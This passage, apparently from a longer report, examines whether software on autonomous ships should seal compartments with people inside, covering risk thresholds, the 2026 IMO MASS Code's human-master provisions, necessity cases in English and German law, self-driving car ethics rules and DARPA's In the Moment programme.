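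Sealing at once costs four lives. Waiting costs 90 lives with probability *p*, and two lives otherwise:

expected deaths from waiting = 90*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 88*p*

Sealing at once gives fewer expected deaths when 2 + 88*p* is more than 4, which means *p* is more than 2/88, or about 2.3 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all four are already dead. Sealing at once then leads to two deaths on average. If the four are alive, waiting leads to an average of 2 + 88*p* deaths, as before. If they are dead, waiting cannot save anyone and puts the other 86 people at risk, leading to an average of 86*p* deaths. The average of these two results is 1 + 87*p*, so sealing at once is now better when *p* is more than 1/87, or about 1.1 per cent.

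Other changes to the example move the threshold too.

| Assumption | Seal at once if *p* is more than |
|---|---|
| All four are alive and two would get out | 2.3 per cent |
| All four are alive and all would get out | 4.4 per cent |
| All four are alive and only one would get out | 1.1 per cent |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that all four are dead | 1.1 per cent |
| There is a 90 per cent chance that all four are dead | 0.23 per cent |
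| All four are alive, two would get out, and a sinking would kill 45 of the 90 | 4.7 per cent |

A machine would need a good estimate of *p* to use any of these thresholds. DC-ARM's experimental fire detector sounded an alarm when the calculated probability of a fire stayed above 85 per cent for three readings in a row. The engineers could check its probabilities by lighting fires, but checking *p* in the same way would require sinking ships.

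Simulation is the obvious substitute, but measuring a small risk takes a great many runs. Minerva-5 lost 21 of its 160 simulated ships, or about 13 per cent. Chance could easily make that figure wrong by five percentage points in either direction, which is more than any threshold in the table. To distinguish a risk of 1.1 per cent from one of 2.3 per cent, a navy would need to observe a thousand or more comparable floods. A modern computer could simulate that many, but the result would depend on the programmers' assumptions about the strength of the walls and the size of the hole. Severe emergencies on warships are rare, as Tate and Cooke point out, so there is little real experience to check those assumptions against.

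The number of people who would get out in the next minute is just as hard to estimate. It depends on injuries, wreckage and whether anyone can reach those trapped from outside. Rescue from outside depends partly on crew size, because a ship with 45 people for damage control has fewer to send to a jammed door than a ship with 105. Even the count of people trapped can be wrong, as it was at first on the Westralia.

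If the machine has no evidence about whether the people inside are alive, its programmers must tell it what to assume. If *p* is 1.5 per cent, a machine that treats people as alive until it has evidence otherwise will wait, while one that assumes a 50 per cent chance that they are alive will seal the compartment. Whether two people get out of the same ship, with the same flood and sensor readings, therefore depends on a default that somebody chose ashore.

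These uncertainties matter most when *p* is close to the threshold, and sometimes it will be far from it. The Squalus was already sinking when Maness closed the door, so even a rough calculation would have shown that a long wait could kill everyone. On a passenger ship that can float with the compartments on both sides of a door flooded, a rough calculation would usually favour waiting. A machine might be useful in clear cases like these, and could warn the officer when the answer depended on a guess.

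The result also depends on how the deaths are counted, which better sensors would not settle. The calculation treats a death the crew causes by closing a door as equal to a death in a sinking. Many people think that killing is worse, and some object to adding up lives at all. If a programmer counted each death from sealing as twice as bad as a death in a sinking, the threshold in the first example would rise from 2.3 to about 4.7 per cent. Counting it as ten times as bad would raise the threshold to about 29 per cent, a bigger change than any of the physical assumptions in the table produces.

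A navy might also want to count the ship itself, since losing a destroyer could lead to deaths elsewhere in a war. If it treated the ship as worth another 100 lives, the threshold would fall from 2/88 to 2/188, or about 1.1 per cent, and a higher value would lower it further. Minerva's score was an extreme case, because it counted only the ship and so made the threshold zero.

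## The 2026 code for autonomous ships and its human master

Someone needs authority over a machine that seals compartments, whatever threshold its programmer chooses. In May 2026 IMO partly settled who that should be on merchant ships by adopting its first code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human interaction. Each of these ships still has a human master, who may work from an office ashore.

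### Which ships the Code covers

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies only to cargo ships, so it would not have covered the Fitzgerald, the Squalus or the Westralia, and it does not cover passenger ferries. It is also voluntary. Its provisions for companies use the word "should", and each government decides how far to require its own ships to follow them. Even so, Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, expects that practice under the Code may shape what governments and the industry consider reasonable.

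According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on a mandatory version of the code will start in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society DNV, calls 2032 the earliest date and notes that IMO may have to revisit the timetable.

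Before then, IMO wants to learn from ships that use the voluntary Code. Its Maritime Safety Committee was due to start planning this trial, called the "experience-building phase", in December 2026, including what data to gather and what would count as evidence. As of 4 December, no decision from that session was public. The trial may matter less than its name suggests, because DNV reports that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing it.

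Unlike IMO's earlier four degrees of autonomy, the Code applies to one function at a time, even on a ship with a full crew. A ship is a MASS only if the technology supports or replaces something the crew would otherwise do. Ordinary automation is not enough, which probably rules out a pump that starts when water reaches a switch. Software that decides in an officer's place when to seal the engine room would probably count.

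The company should record whether a person or software performs each function in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. The government whose flag the ship flies then approves this division of tasks. A company that wanted software to seal compartments would have to document that choice and get an official to accept it, whereas with the naval controller of 2000 it only took a change to one setting.

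### What the master should be able to do

Under IMO's Code, one human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, whether people or software are operating it. Command can pass between several masters during a voyage, but each new one should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master has the same overriding authority as masters of other ships. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is.

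Crew and remote operators should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions where appropriate, and step in or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. When an emergency alarm goes off, the master and other designated people should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) worked from an advanced draft of the Code and saw a contradiction. IMO defines an autonomous system as one that can determine its actions without human intervention, yet requires humans to oversee it. She doubted that any function could be completely autonomous under such rules. The definition and the requirement are compatible if a human supervises the automation. But she seems right that the Code leaves little or no room for a machine to seal a compartment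 and inform the officer only afterwards.

The code does not specify how long "ample time" is. If a compartment flooded as fast as Berthing 2 did, no interface could give a remote master ample time to work out who was inside. A company that took the provision seriously would have to let people on the spot control such a door or keep it shut in advance. If it automated the door anyway, the master would have an override but little time to decide whether to use it.

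IMO also gives no figure for how much danger to the ship would justify sealing someone in. It defines an intolerable risk circularly, as one that is "neither negligible nor tolerable", so the programmer would still have to set the threshold.

The provisions on records are more concrete. Systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the software and the remote operators did, and investigators should have access to it. Such a log would have settled when the Westralia's crew released the gas, and it could show whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene. It would be much less useful for finding out what a sailor at a hatch had heard from below.

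### What may act automatically

Under the IMO Code, software mainly provides information during a flood. A stability control system should report which compartments are flooding and how the ship is sitting in the water, to help people assess whether it will survive. The system should also suggest remedies when an undamaged ship fails its stability criteria. The flooding chapter neither mentions nor forbids closing doors automatically, but the ship would still have to meet the existing SOLAS rules on watertight integrity.

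The fire chapter leaves more room for automatic action. It provides for telling crew and remote operators about "any actions taken by" fire protection systems, which implies that some will act by themselves. One device should detect a fire and an independent one should confirm it. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a second alarm should sound throughout the ship. People on board and on shore should be able to start and stop each active fire protection measure separately. These measures include containing the fire, which presumably means closing doors and vents.

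For navigation, IMO also recommends an override that works immediately and is independent of the system it controls. The fire chapter has no matching provision. If one computer both closes a fire door and carries the command to reopen it, a single fault could trap someone and disable the override. A company could avoid this by applying the navigation standard to its fire doors.

The older ban on automatic gas release still applies, because the Code supplements IMO's existing rules. The flag government that approves an autonomous ship can also grant exceptions to the ban. An owner whose engine room is empty for months at a time would have a good case for one, but automatic release would endanger anyone who went in to make repairs.

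The Code recommends that people be able to isolate the extinguishing system safely, and check that it is isolated, before anyone enters the space. The system should also give a warning aboard before and during any release. A separate provision calls for measures to stop software or remote operators from starting machinery while someone is working on it.

### A fire with technicians aboard

Suppose a cargo ship that normally sails with no one aboard has a broken cooling pump. Two technicians board at sea to repair it, and the link to shore is poor. While both are in the engine room, a fuel line catches fire.

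IMO classes maintenance workers as third parties, not crew, but they are people on board, so the master should have come with them. If the technicians isolated the gas system before they went in, neither the software nor an operator ashore can gas them. But the gas is then unavailable when the fire starts. Somebody has to decide when to restore it, and the Code gives no test for that. A cautious company might require the master to see both technicians before anyone restores the gas.

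The master should now be able to take control from the remote centre. Only one place can have control at a time, so the designers need to have provided a way to take control on board without relying on the poor link. Three parties could then conceivably seal the room.

| Who or what seals it | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Master aboard | Responsibility for the ship | Alarms and sensor readings, plus anything they can see, hear or learn by radio |
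| Operator ashore | Company procedures, under the master | Whatever the link still carries |
| Software | The division of tasks that the government approved | Fire, smoke and temperature sensors |

The Code has no specific provision for sensors that detect a person in a burning room. The master can at least try to account for two technicians by radio. What the operator ashore can see depends on how the company ranked its data, because IMO recommends ranking data in advance so that the most important gets through when the link weakens. If the company ranked engine temperatures above camera pictures, the operator might know how hot the room was but not that someone was crawling towards the door.

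Counting lives gives the master little reason to close that door, because two people are trapped and only one other person is aboard. If each technician has one chance in ten of escaping, by the calculation used for the Fitzgerald, closing the door saves more lives on average only if leaving it open adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship and the master. That threshold is far higher than on the crowded destroyer.

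The master is the only other person aboard, so closing the door on two people would be for the master's own safety. Anyone who agrees with Walzer about accepting extra risk would want the master to wait even longer. The result would be different if the ship carried explosive cargo and lay next to other ships or a town, because the people there would also have to be counted.

If the master closes the door, the master is fairly clearly responsible for that decision. If the software closes it, the master is still responsible for the safe operation of the ship, but the organisations that developed, installed and ran the software should also be able to account for its performance. These responsibilities are operational. Leite Neves da Luz points out that the Code does not settle civil or criminal liability, so the technicians' families would have to ask a court who was legally to blame.

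### The capability gap

An owner might leave the master ashore anyway, since the Code is voluntary and the repair was only meant to take an afternoon. The master would then be responsible for the two technicians but might be unable to help them. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a capability gap, in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise that responsibility. It differs from the responsibility gap that philosophers discuss, in which nobody seems answerable for what a machine did. In a capability gap, an identifiable, certified person is answerable but may have been unable to act, for example because their screen froze.

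Conventional ships can have the same problem. The Navy held the Fitzgerald's captain responsible although he was stuck in his cabin, but the sailors at the hatch could see the water and act in his place. On a ship whose master and operators are all ashore, no trained person is aboard to do that.

Leite Neves da Luz lists four things a master needs. The first two are accurate information that the master can understand and enough time to use it. The third is clear lines of authority between the master, the operators and the company. The fourth is a way for investigators to find out afterwards whether the master could really have intervened. On a poor link, the first two are likely to fail together, because a master who distrusts an old picture will use up time waiting for a newer one.

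Running several ships from one centre could widen the gap. IMO allows this and provides for sorting alerts by ship and passing some to another workstation. It permits only one master per ship at a time, but appears to set no limit on how many ships one master may be in charge of. A storm could easily cause emergencies on two of those ships at once.

If the link fails completely, the ship may have to enter what the Code calls a fallback state, which the ship's designers have defined and tested beforehand. This response should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. IMO does not rank these, although sealing a burning engine room could protect the other three while killing people inside. If the designers had chosen sealing as the response to a fire, their rule would determine what happened to the technicians when the master was least able to intervene,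 yet the master would still be responsible.

This seems a more serious weakness than the contradiction Friedman found, because a ship could have it even with a certificate, a qualified master and a working override. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trial period to include attempted overrides under time pressure, weak communication links and software updates that change who does what. Near misses and failed interventions would reveal more than a count of voyages without casualties. This is persuasive because a ship could complete hundreds of voyages before anyone urgently needed to reopen a door. Shipping Australia, an industry association, also wants the IMO to treat the period as a stress test rather than a passive reporting exercise.

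### Taking the crew off

On a ship with nobody aboard, the software could close every door and release the gas within seconds of confirming a fire. It would not need to sound an alarm or wait for a headcount, because nobody could be trapped. It would only have to choose between the engine room and the cargo, and a machine could reasonably make that choice. For long voyages with ordinary cargo, removing the crew is probably a better answer to the sacrifice dilemma than any improvement in how a machine weighs lives.

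However, the software must correctly determine that the ship is empty. A stowaway, or a technician who missed the boat back, would be in more danger than on a crewed ship, because nobody would be looking for them. An owner could count everyone who boards and leaves, and program the system to treat the ship as occupied whenever the count is uncertain.

Removing the crew also won't help most ships soon. IMO notes that few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated so far, although successful trials are increasing. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, described attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Many of these will still have people aboard. Passenger ships, which have the most people at risk on both sides of a door, can't use this solution at all.

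### Rescue without a crew

Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges governments to make the masters of their ships help anyone in danger at sea. Masters must also go to people in distress with all possible speed when this can reasonably be expected of them. They need not put their ship, crew or passengers in serious danger. If no one is aboard, only the ship is at risk, so its master has less excuse than others for staying away.

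Its master also has far fewer means of helping people. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists search and rescue, along with firefighting by personnel, among the problems IMO found when it reviewed its treaties for autonomous ships. The 2026 Code recommends a rescue plan for each ship and equipment that people can use safely without a crew. A fit swimmer might manage to climb a ladder or a net, but someone unconscious or numb with cold could not, and there would be nobody to go down for them. The handle on a powered watertight door likewise helps only someone who is able to use it.

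A remote master can at least steer the ship towards survivors, but may have to choose between them. If six people are in one life raft and two are in another drifting the opposite way, the ship may reach only one raft in time. *The Moral Machine at Sea*, a conference presentation, takes up this kind of problem when it names the moral limits of machines in lifesaving under article 98 as one of three main tensions between autonomous ships and existing law. Choosing between rafts is still easier to justify by the number of people saved than sealing a hatch is. It resembles triage, because the ship fails to reach some people but does not shut anyone in.

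Once the survivors are aboard, the older dilemma can return. Under the IMO Code, the master should be on the ship whenever people are. Yet for people rescued from the sea, the Code recommends a way to communicate with the remote operations centre, which only makes sense if the master may still be ashore. The survivors might be injured and would not know the ship. Nobody would have isolated the gas before they came aboard, because their arrival was unplanned. If a fire broke out, some of them could be behind a door that the others needed shut, and the software might be using settings meant for an empty ship.

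The IMO already distinguishes between operating a ship with and without people aboard. Designers could use that distinction to block automatic sealing and gas release as soon as a rescue begins, before any survivors board.

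## The law on killing some to save others: aircraft and self-driving cars

IMO's code for autonomous ships leaves criminal liability to national courts, which have rarely had to decide whether someone may kill a few people to save more. In the best-known cases, English judges ruled on a killing in a lifeboat and on an operation to separate conjoined twins, and a German court ruled on shooting down hijacked airliners. An official commission later considered what the software in self-driving cars may do.

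### Dudley and Stephens

Necessity is the legal defence that a normally criminal act was the only way to prevent a greater harm. The English case that limits it most arose from the sinking of the yacht Mignonette in 1884. The captain, Thomas Dudley, escaped in an open boat with two crewmen and the ship's boy, Richard Parker. They had two tins of turnips and caught one turtle. After seven days without food and five without water, Dudley and one of the crewmen, Edwin Stephens, killed Parker for food. The third man refused to take part. A passing ship picked the survivors up four days later, and once ashore they freely admitted what they had done. Sir Henry Brooke, one of the three appeal judges in the conjoined twins case, recounts these events in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (Brooke, 2015).

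In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. The five judges of the England and Wales High Court still held that killing him was murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. A defence of necessity would leave that decision to the person who stood to gain from it, and Dudley and Stephens had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting".

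An officer who closes a hatch usually protects himself from the water as well. A machine has nothing to gain, so that part of Coleridge's objection doesn't apply to it. But a programmer would have to write down in advance how to compare the lives, even if only by counting them.

Coleridge excluded "all the incidents of war" from the ruling, so it does not settle what a captain may do in battle. He agreed with an American decision that sailors had no right to throw passengers overboard to save themselves, although he found it strange that the court wanted a ballot to choose the victims. In his view, a captain might have a duty to die for the crew, and the crew for the passengers. Such a duty counts against sailors who save themselves by sacrificing others. It is less clear whether it permits an officer to shut in some of the crew to save passengers, because a duty to give up one's own life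 does not obviously let someone else take it.

Coleridge acknowledged that judges sometimes set standards they could not meet themselves, and left any mercy to the Crown. Dudley and Stephens served only six months in prison.

### The ladder at Zeebrugge

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium. An army corporal told the inquest that he and dozens of others were in the water near the foot of a rope ladder that led to safety. A young man, unable to move from cold or fear, had blocked the ladder for at least ten minutes. The corporal eventually told people to push the man off. Nobody saw him again, and the corporal and many others climbed out.

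No English court has decided whether this was murder. Legal scholars discuss the account mainly as a test case, and the Court of Appeal set out their views in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). John Smith, a professor of criminal law, thought a judge could distinguish it from Dudley and Stephens for two reasons. Nobody had to choose a victim, because the young man was already identified by his position on the ladder. He was also, through no fault of his own, keeping others from a place they had a right and an urgent need to reach.

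Smith's first reason fits a sailor in a flooding compartment, because the collision has singled that sailor out. His second reason usually does not, because the water is endangering the others and the sailor is not in their way. It fits better when someone is climbing through a hatch that the crew need to shut, because that person is physically keeping it open.

Another scholar, Glanville Williams, thought that a captain who decides who may enter the first lifeboat would not be guilty of killing those left behind, even if he kept them back with a revolver and had to fire it. This view gives a captain considerable power over who lives. But he is sharing out places in a boat, which is closer to triage than to closing the only exit from a flooded room.

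### The conjoined twins

In August 2000 a woman from the Maltese island of Gozo gave birth in Manchester to conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs barely worked, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain on Jodie's heart to kill both twins within months. Separating them would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life but kill Mary within minutes. The parents, devout Catholics, refused consent, so the hospital asked the courts whether it could operate without it.

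All three appeal judges said yes, but for different reasons.

| Judge | Why the operation was lawful | How the reason fits a sailor behind a hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | The doctors could defend Jodie against a fatal threat that Mary posed in all innocence | Poorly: the threat comes from the water |
| Brooke | Necessity: the operation prevented a greater evil | Possibly, if the ship would otherwise be lost |
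| Walker | The purpose was to save Jodie, and Mary would die because her own body could not keep her alive | Partly: the purpose is similar, but the sailor could live if he got out |

The judges would not excuse the surgeons through the doctrine of double effect, although Walker's reasoning comes close to it. English criminal law treats a death as intended if the person who causes it knows it is virtually certain, even if they regret it. In Brooke's example, someone who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance on its cargo is guilty of murdering the crew. By that test, an officer who shut a hatch on people certain to drown would have intended to kill them. The officer would need a justification, and the real purpose of the order would not be enough.

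Ward tried to stop anyone from extending the decision. He wrote that it applied only where one person could not be saved without causing another's death, the other's continued existence would inevitably kill the first within a short time, and the other could never live independently. A healthy sailor meets neither of the last two conditions.

Brooke's version of necessity could cover more cases. He took three requirements from the Victorian jurist Sir James Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be out of proportion to the harm avoided. Lloyd Maness, who briefly held the door of the sinking Squalus open before closing it, would have had a good case under these tests. The crew of the Fitzgerald would have had more trouble showing that the evil was inevitable, since their ship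 might have stayed afloat anyway. English law did not apply to these American sailors, but their cases show how much a necessity defence would depend on the same uncertain estimate that a programmer needs.

Brooke also considered a pilotless aircraft, out of control and low on fuel, heading for a crowded town. He thought the reasoning about the ladder would apply to shooting it down over waste ground, because the people aboard were "destined to die". He made this remark in passing, and the case did not depend on it. Six years later, German judges rejected much the same argument in a case about hijacked aircraft.

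### The German airliner judgment

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. About half an hour after the hijacking began, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after the authorities met his demands.

This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if somebody meant to use the aircraft to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The air force first had to try to warn the aircraft and turn it away. *On treating persons as ends* (Moller, 2006) called this section the most controversial part of the Act.

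Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the section void. The ruling rested partly on limits to the federal government's power to use military weapons inside the country, and partly on the right to life and human dignity, which is the part that bears on machines. Under the German constitution, the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft could not escape the hijackers or the missile. If the state shot them down, it would kill them "as a means to save others" and decide by itself whether they lived.

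Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges replied that people's lives and dignity have the same protection however long they have left to live. They also doubted that anyone could reliably know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that even in perfect weather, an interceptor's crew could learn little about what was happening aboard the hijacked plane, and that people could usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation could change within seconds, while messages had to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground. The passengers might overpower the hijackers after the minister had given the order.

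The court rejected three other arguments:

- That people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down if hijackers seize it. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- That the people aboard had become part of the weapon. The judges said this treated them as things.
- That citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the community. The judges left open whether such a duty could exist when the survival of the state was at stake, but a hijacking of this kind did not threaten that.

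The court accepted that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but held that the state could do so only by constitutional means.

The court held, however, that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would respect their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for what they had chosen to do. The attackers could also remove any doubt about their intentions by turning away or landing. The court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned aircraft either. It still struck down the whole section, because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.

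### The main criticism

The main criticism of the judgment is that it protects the last minutes of people who will die anyway while letting others die who could have lived. The people in the target building are as helpless as the passengers. When the judges discussed aircraft carrying only attackers, they recognised that people on the ground typically cannot get out of the way. If the state may not treat the passengers as objects, it is fair to ask why it may leave the people in the building to the hijackers.

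The court's answer depends on the difference between killing people and failing to protect them. It will not convince anyone who thinks the state should be judged mainly by how many people survive. Someone who accepts the difference may still object to the phrase "as a means". As with closing a hatch, the deaths do not help to save anyone, because the missile would stop an empty aircraft just as well. A defender of the judgment could reply by raising the problem of closeness, which is harder to avoid with a missile than with a hatch.

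The uncertainty argument looks stronger. In Frankfurt, half an hour of watching showed that the threat was much less serious than it had seemed. Someone who rejected the court's whole argument about dignity could still oppose a law that allowed killing on such poor information. However, better information would weaken the uncertainty argument but not the one about dignity.

This distinction matters for the calculations in earlier sections. A machine could give less weight to a compartment because the people inside may already be dead, or because they may be alive but unlikely to get out. The first is a question of fact, and the German reasoning gives no special protection to a room with nobody alive in it. The second resembles the "doomed anyway" argument. The Fitzgerald calculation applied this second kind of discount when it counted seven living sailors, each with a one-in-ten chance of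 escaping, as 0.7. A German court might well object to a law that told a machine to do that.

### Programming a car

In June 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 guidelines in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Its chairman, Udo di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). He was not among the judges who signed the court's 2006 ruling. The commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers.

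The commission held that a real choice between one human life and another cannot be standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt, because it depends on the particular situation and on how the people in it behave. Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us* reports the commission's view that such dilemmas have no single correct answer. Yet the commission accepted that, under strict conditions, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries could be justifiable".

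These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a car can hit either five people or one, software that reduces injuries will steer towards the one, following a choice between lives that an engineer programmed beforehand.

The commission tried to reconcile them by considering the risks before anyone knows who will be in the accident. It thought such programming might be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Suppose six people are about to cross a road, and chance will put five of them on one side and one on the other. Each person has a five in six chance of being hit if the car is programmed to hit the larger group, and a one in six chance if it is programmed to hit the smaller one. Before they know their positions, all six, including the person who is eventually killed, would choose the second program.

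This works only if everyone is equally likely to end up alone. Programming cars to spare the larger group would make bus passengers safer but put somebody who always cycles to work alone at greater risk. The commission also ruled out sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, so a car could not save its passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement. Its permission is therefore much narrower than "save the greatest number", and most clearly covers braking early, keeping a safe distance and other measures that make everyone safer.

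The commission was firmer about personal characteristics. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car must not choose between a child and an older person on such grounds because doing so would violate human dignity.

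Germany put this rule into law in 2021, in section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. A vehicle that can operate without a driver must have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm, and the system must put human life above other interests. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh the people by personal characteristics such as age. The section does not specify whether the system may consider the number of people at risk, for example by endangering one person to save five.

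A similar rule would be easy to write for ships, and it would stop designers from, for example, treating an injured sailor as worth less than a healthy one. It is less clear whether the rule would stop them from putting passengers ahead of crew, since being an engineer is a job, not a bodily characteristic, and Coleridge thought that crews owed passengers a special duty.

### How far this protects a ship's crew

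A ship's crew are not bystanders. They are trained for emergencies, and fighting a flood or a fire is part of their work. But the German judges gave an airliner's crew the same protection as its passengers, and rejected the idea that either had consented to being shot down. On that reasoning, taking a job at sea would not allow the state to have someone killed for the benefit of the others aboard. (Whether a naval oath changes what sailors have accepted is a separate question.)

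The law is less settled for war. The German court considered the use of force outside a state of war, and Coleridge excluded war from his 1884 judgment. Neither exception clearly covers the Fitzgerald or the Westralia, which were naval ships in peacetime.

The court also put great weight on the helplessness of the people aboard the aircraft. Someone in an engine room filling with carbon dioxide has about as little control over what happens to them as a passenger on an aircraft about to be shot down. This makes releasing the gas much harder to defend than closing a powered door that the people behind it can reopen.

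The judgment binds the German state, not private shipping companies. But under IMO's code for autonomous ships, a government approves which decisions the software makes. If German officials approved software that could seal people in, the families of anyone it killed could argue that the state had authorised the killing. The argument would be weaker than in the airliner case, because closing a door kills less directly than firing a missile and the crew may have benefited from the rule earlier in the voyage.

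Suppose a ferry carries 300 passengers and 10 engineers, and automatic sealing lowers the yearly chance of losing the ship and everyone aboard by *d*. Let *c* be the yearly chance that the system kills a particular engineer who would otherwise have lived. Each passenger is safer by *d*, but each engineer is safer only if *c* is less than *d*. The system still saves lives overall as long as *c* is less than 31 times *d*, because 10 × *c* is then less than 310 × *d*.

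If *d* is one in 10,000, a system with a 20 in 10,000 chance of killing each engineer in a given year would still save lives on average, so it would pass a simple count of lives. But it would fail the commission's test of equal benefit, because it would leave the engineers far worse off than having no system. A system with *c* at half of *d* would be much easier to defend to the engineers, but it would still fail a strict reading of that test, because they would gain only half as much as the passengers.

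On a destroyer where everyone sleeps below and takes turns in the machinery spaces, the risks would be more even. The test is therefore easier to meet on a warship than on a ferry, at least among sailors with similar duties.

### Excusing afterwards and authorising beforehand

Stephen wrote that cases in which necessity might excuse a crime "cannot be defined beforehand", and that a jury should judge them afterwards. One of his examples was a ship that can avoid a collision only by running down a small boat. He worried that if the law spelled out exceptions, people would be too ready to think their own situation fitted one. Someone who programs a ship to avoid collisions has to define such cases before they happen, which Stephen advised against.

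Part of the difficulty is that a court may let someone off for two different reasons. In *Perka v The Queen*, a Canadian case that Brooke discussed, the majority treated necessity as an excuse for people under pressure that nobody could withstand. The act remains wrong, but the court takes pity on the person who did it. That might help a sailor who shut a hatch with water rising around them, but it could hardly help a programmer who chose the same outcome at a desk two years earlier. As the philosopher Patrick Lin put it in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and law and ethics treat these differently from decisions made in the moment.

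A justification would be more useful to the programmer than an excuse, because it means that the act was right in the circumstances, whoever did it and however calmly. *Necessity as a Justification in Re A (Children)* argues that Brooke's decision should be read as resting on a justification. Brooke wrote that English law draws no clear line between the two, and that necessity does not require an emergency in the ordinary sense, which gives a programmer some support. But Bertha Wilson, a judge in the Canadian case who wanted to keep necessity as a justification, could not see how it could ever cover homicide. She also rejected any test that merely compared the number of lives saved with the number lost.

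German law makes the separation sharper. The Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could not make it lawful in advance to order an airliner shot down, but it declined to say whether someone who gave that order would be guilty of a crime. A minister might therefore escape punishment for an order that no statute could have allowed. The 2017 commission applied the same idea to driving. A person who killed someone in an emergency to save several others would be acting unlawfully, but perhaps without guilt. The commission thought that such a judgement, which a court makes by looking back at special circumstances, could not readily be turned into a general rule or a program.

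The Court of Appeal did approve a killing in advance in the case of the conjoined twins, but it approved only one operation on two known patients. The judges had detailed medical evidence, heard from twelve barristers and gave judgment 18 days after the hearing began. Brooke thought that doctors would nearly always have time to bring such a case to court, but nobody on a flooding ship has that time. A ship's program would be closer to a standing rule that let hospitals separate any twins who met certain criteria, and Ward wrote his conditions to keep the judgment from becoming that kind of precedent.

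Parliaments authorise lesser harms in advance. The Court of Appeal listed British statutes that contain defences of this type, including laws on fire services, road traffic and criminal damage. A government could likewise allow software to ruin an engine or flood a cargo hold to save the ship. The owner could claim on the insurance, and if the software had misjudged the danger, the government could change the rule before the next voyage.

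## DARPA's triage programme: algorithms matched to trusted people

The German commission on self-driving cars thought that a choice between lives depended too much on the situation to be programmed. In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme, In the Moment, to find out whether a machine could make such choices the way a particular trusted person would. Most of the published experiments have used triage. DARPA's main test of success is whether people would let the machine decide, which does not show whether they should.

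### What DARPA wanted

DARPA's invitation to researchers, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), describes difficult decisions as those that have no right answer and on which trusted people often disagree. Uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values make them harder. DARPA wanted software that could make these decisions by itself and excluded any proposal that needed a person to make or supervise them.

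The invitation gives two examples of how armed forces might use such software. A small unit with little medical training could carry an algorithm modelled on a group of experienced medics. In a field hospital, the commander, perhaps a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon, could tune an algorithm to decide as they would. Like the master of an autonomous ship, the commander would probably have to answer for the algorithm's decisions, and so would have good reason to want a close match.

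Engineers usually test a program by comparing its answers with correct ones, but they cannot do this if no correct answers exist. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so researchers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range of outlines experts have drawn. In the Moment would similarly compare the machine's decisions with the range of decisions trusted people make.

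The comparison is weaker than it looks. Radiologists disagree about an organ's outline because they cannot see its edge clearly, but the edge is real, so an outline in the middle of theirs is probably close to the truth. Two medics who know exactly the same facts can still disagree about whom to treat first, so all we know about a triage decision in the middle of the range is that many medics would have made it.

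### From a medic's answers to a score

DARPA's plan had five steps:

1. Researchers put hard choices, called probes, to a small pool of people whom others already trust with such decisions, perhaps three to five of them.
2. From the answers, they work out each person's decision-maker attributes, meaning tendencies such as accepting or avoiding risk.
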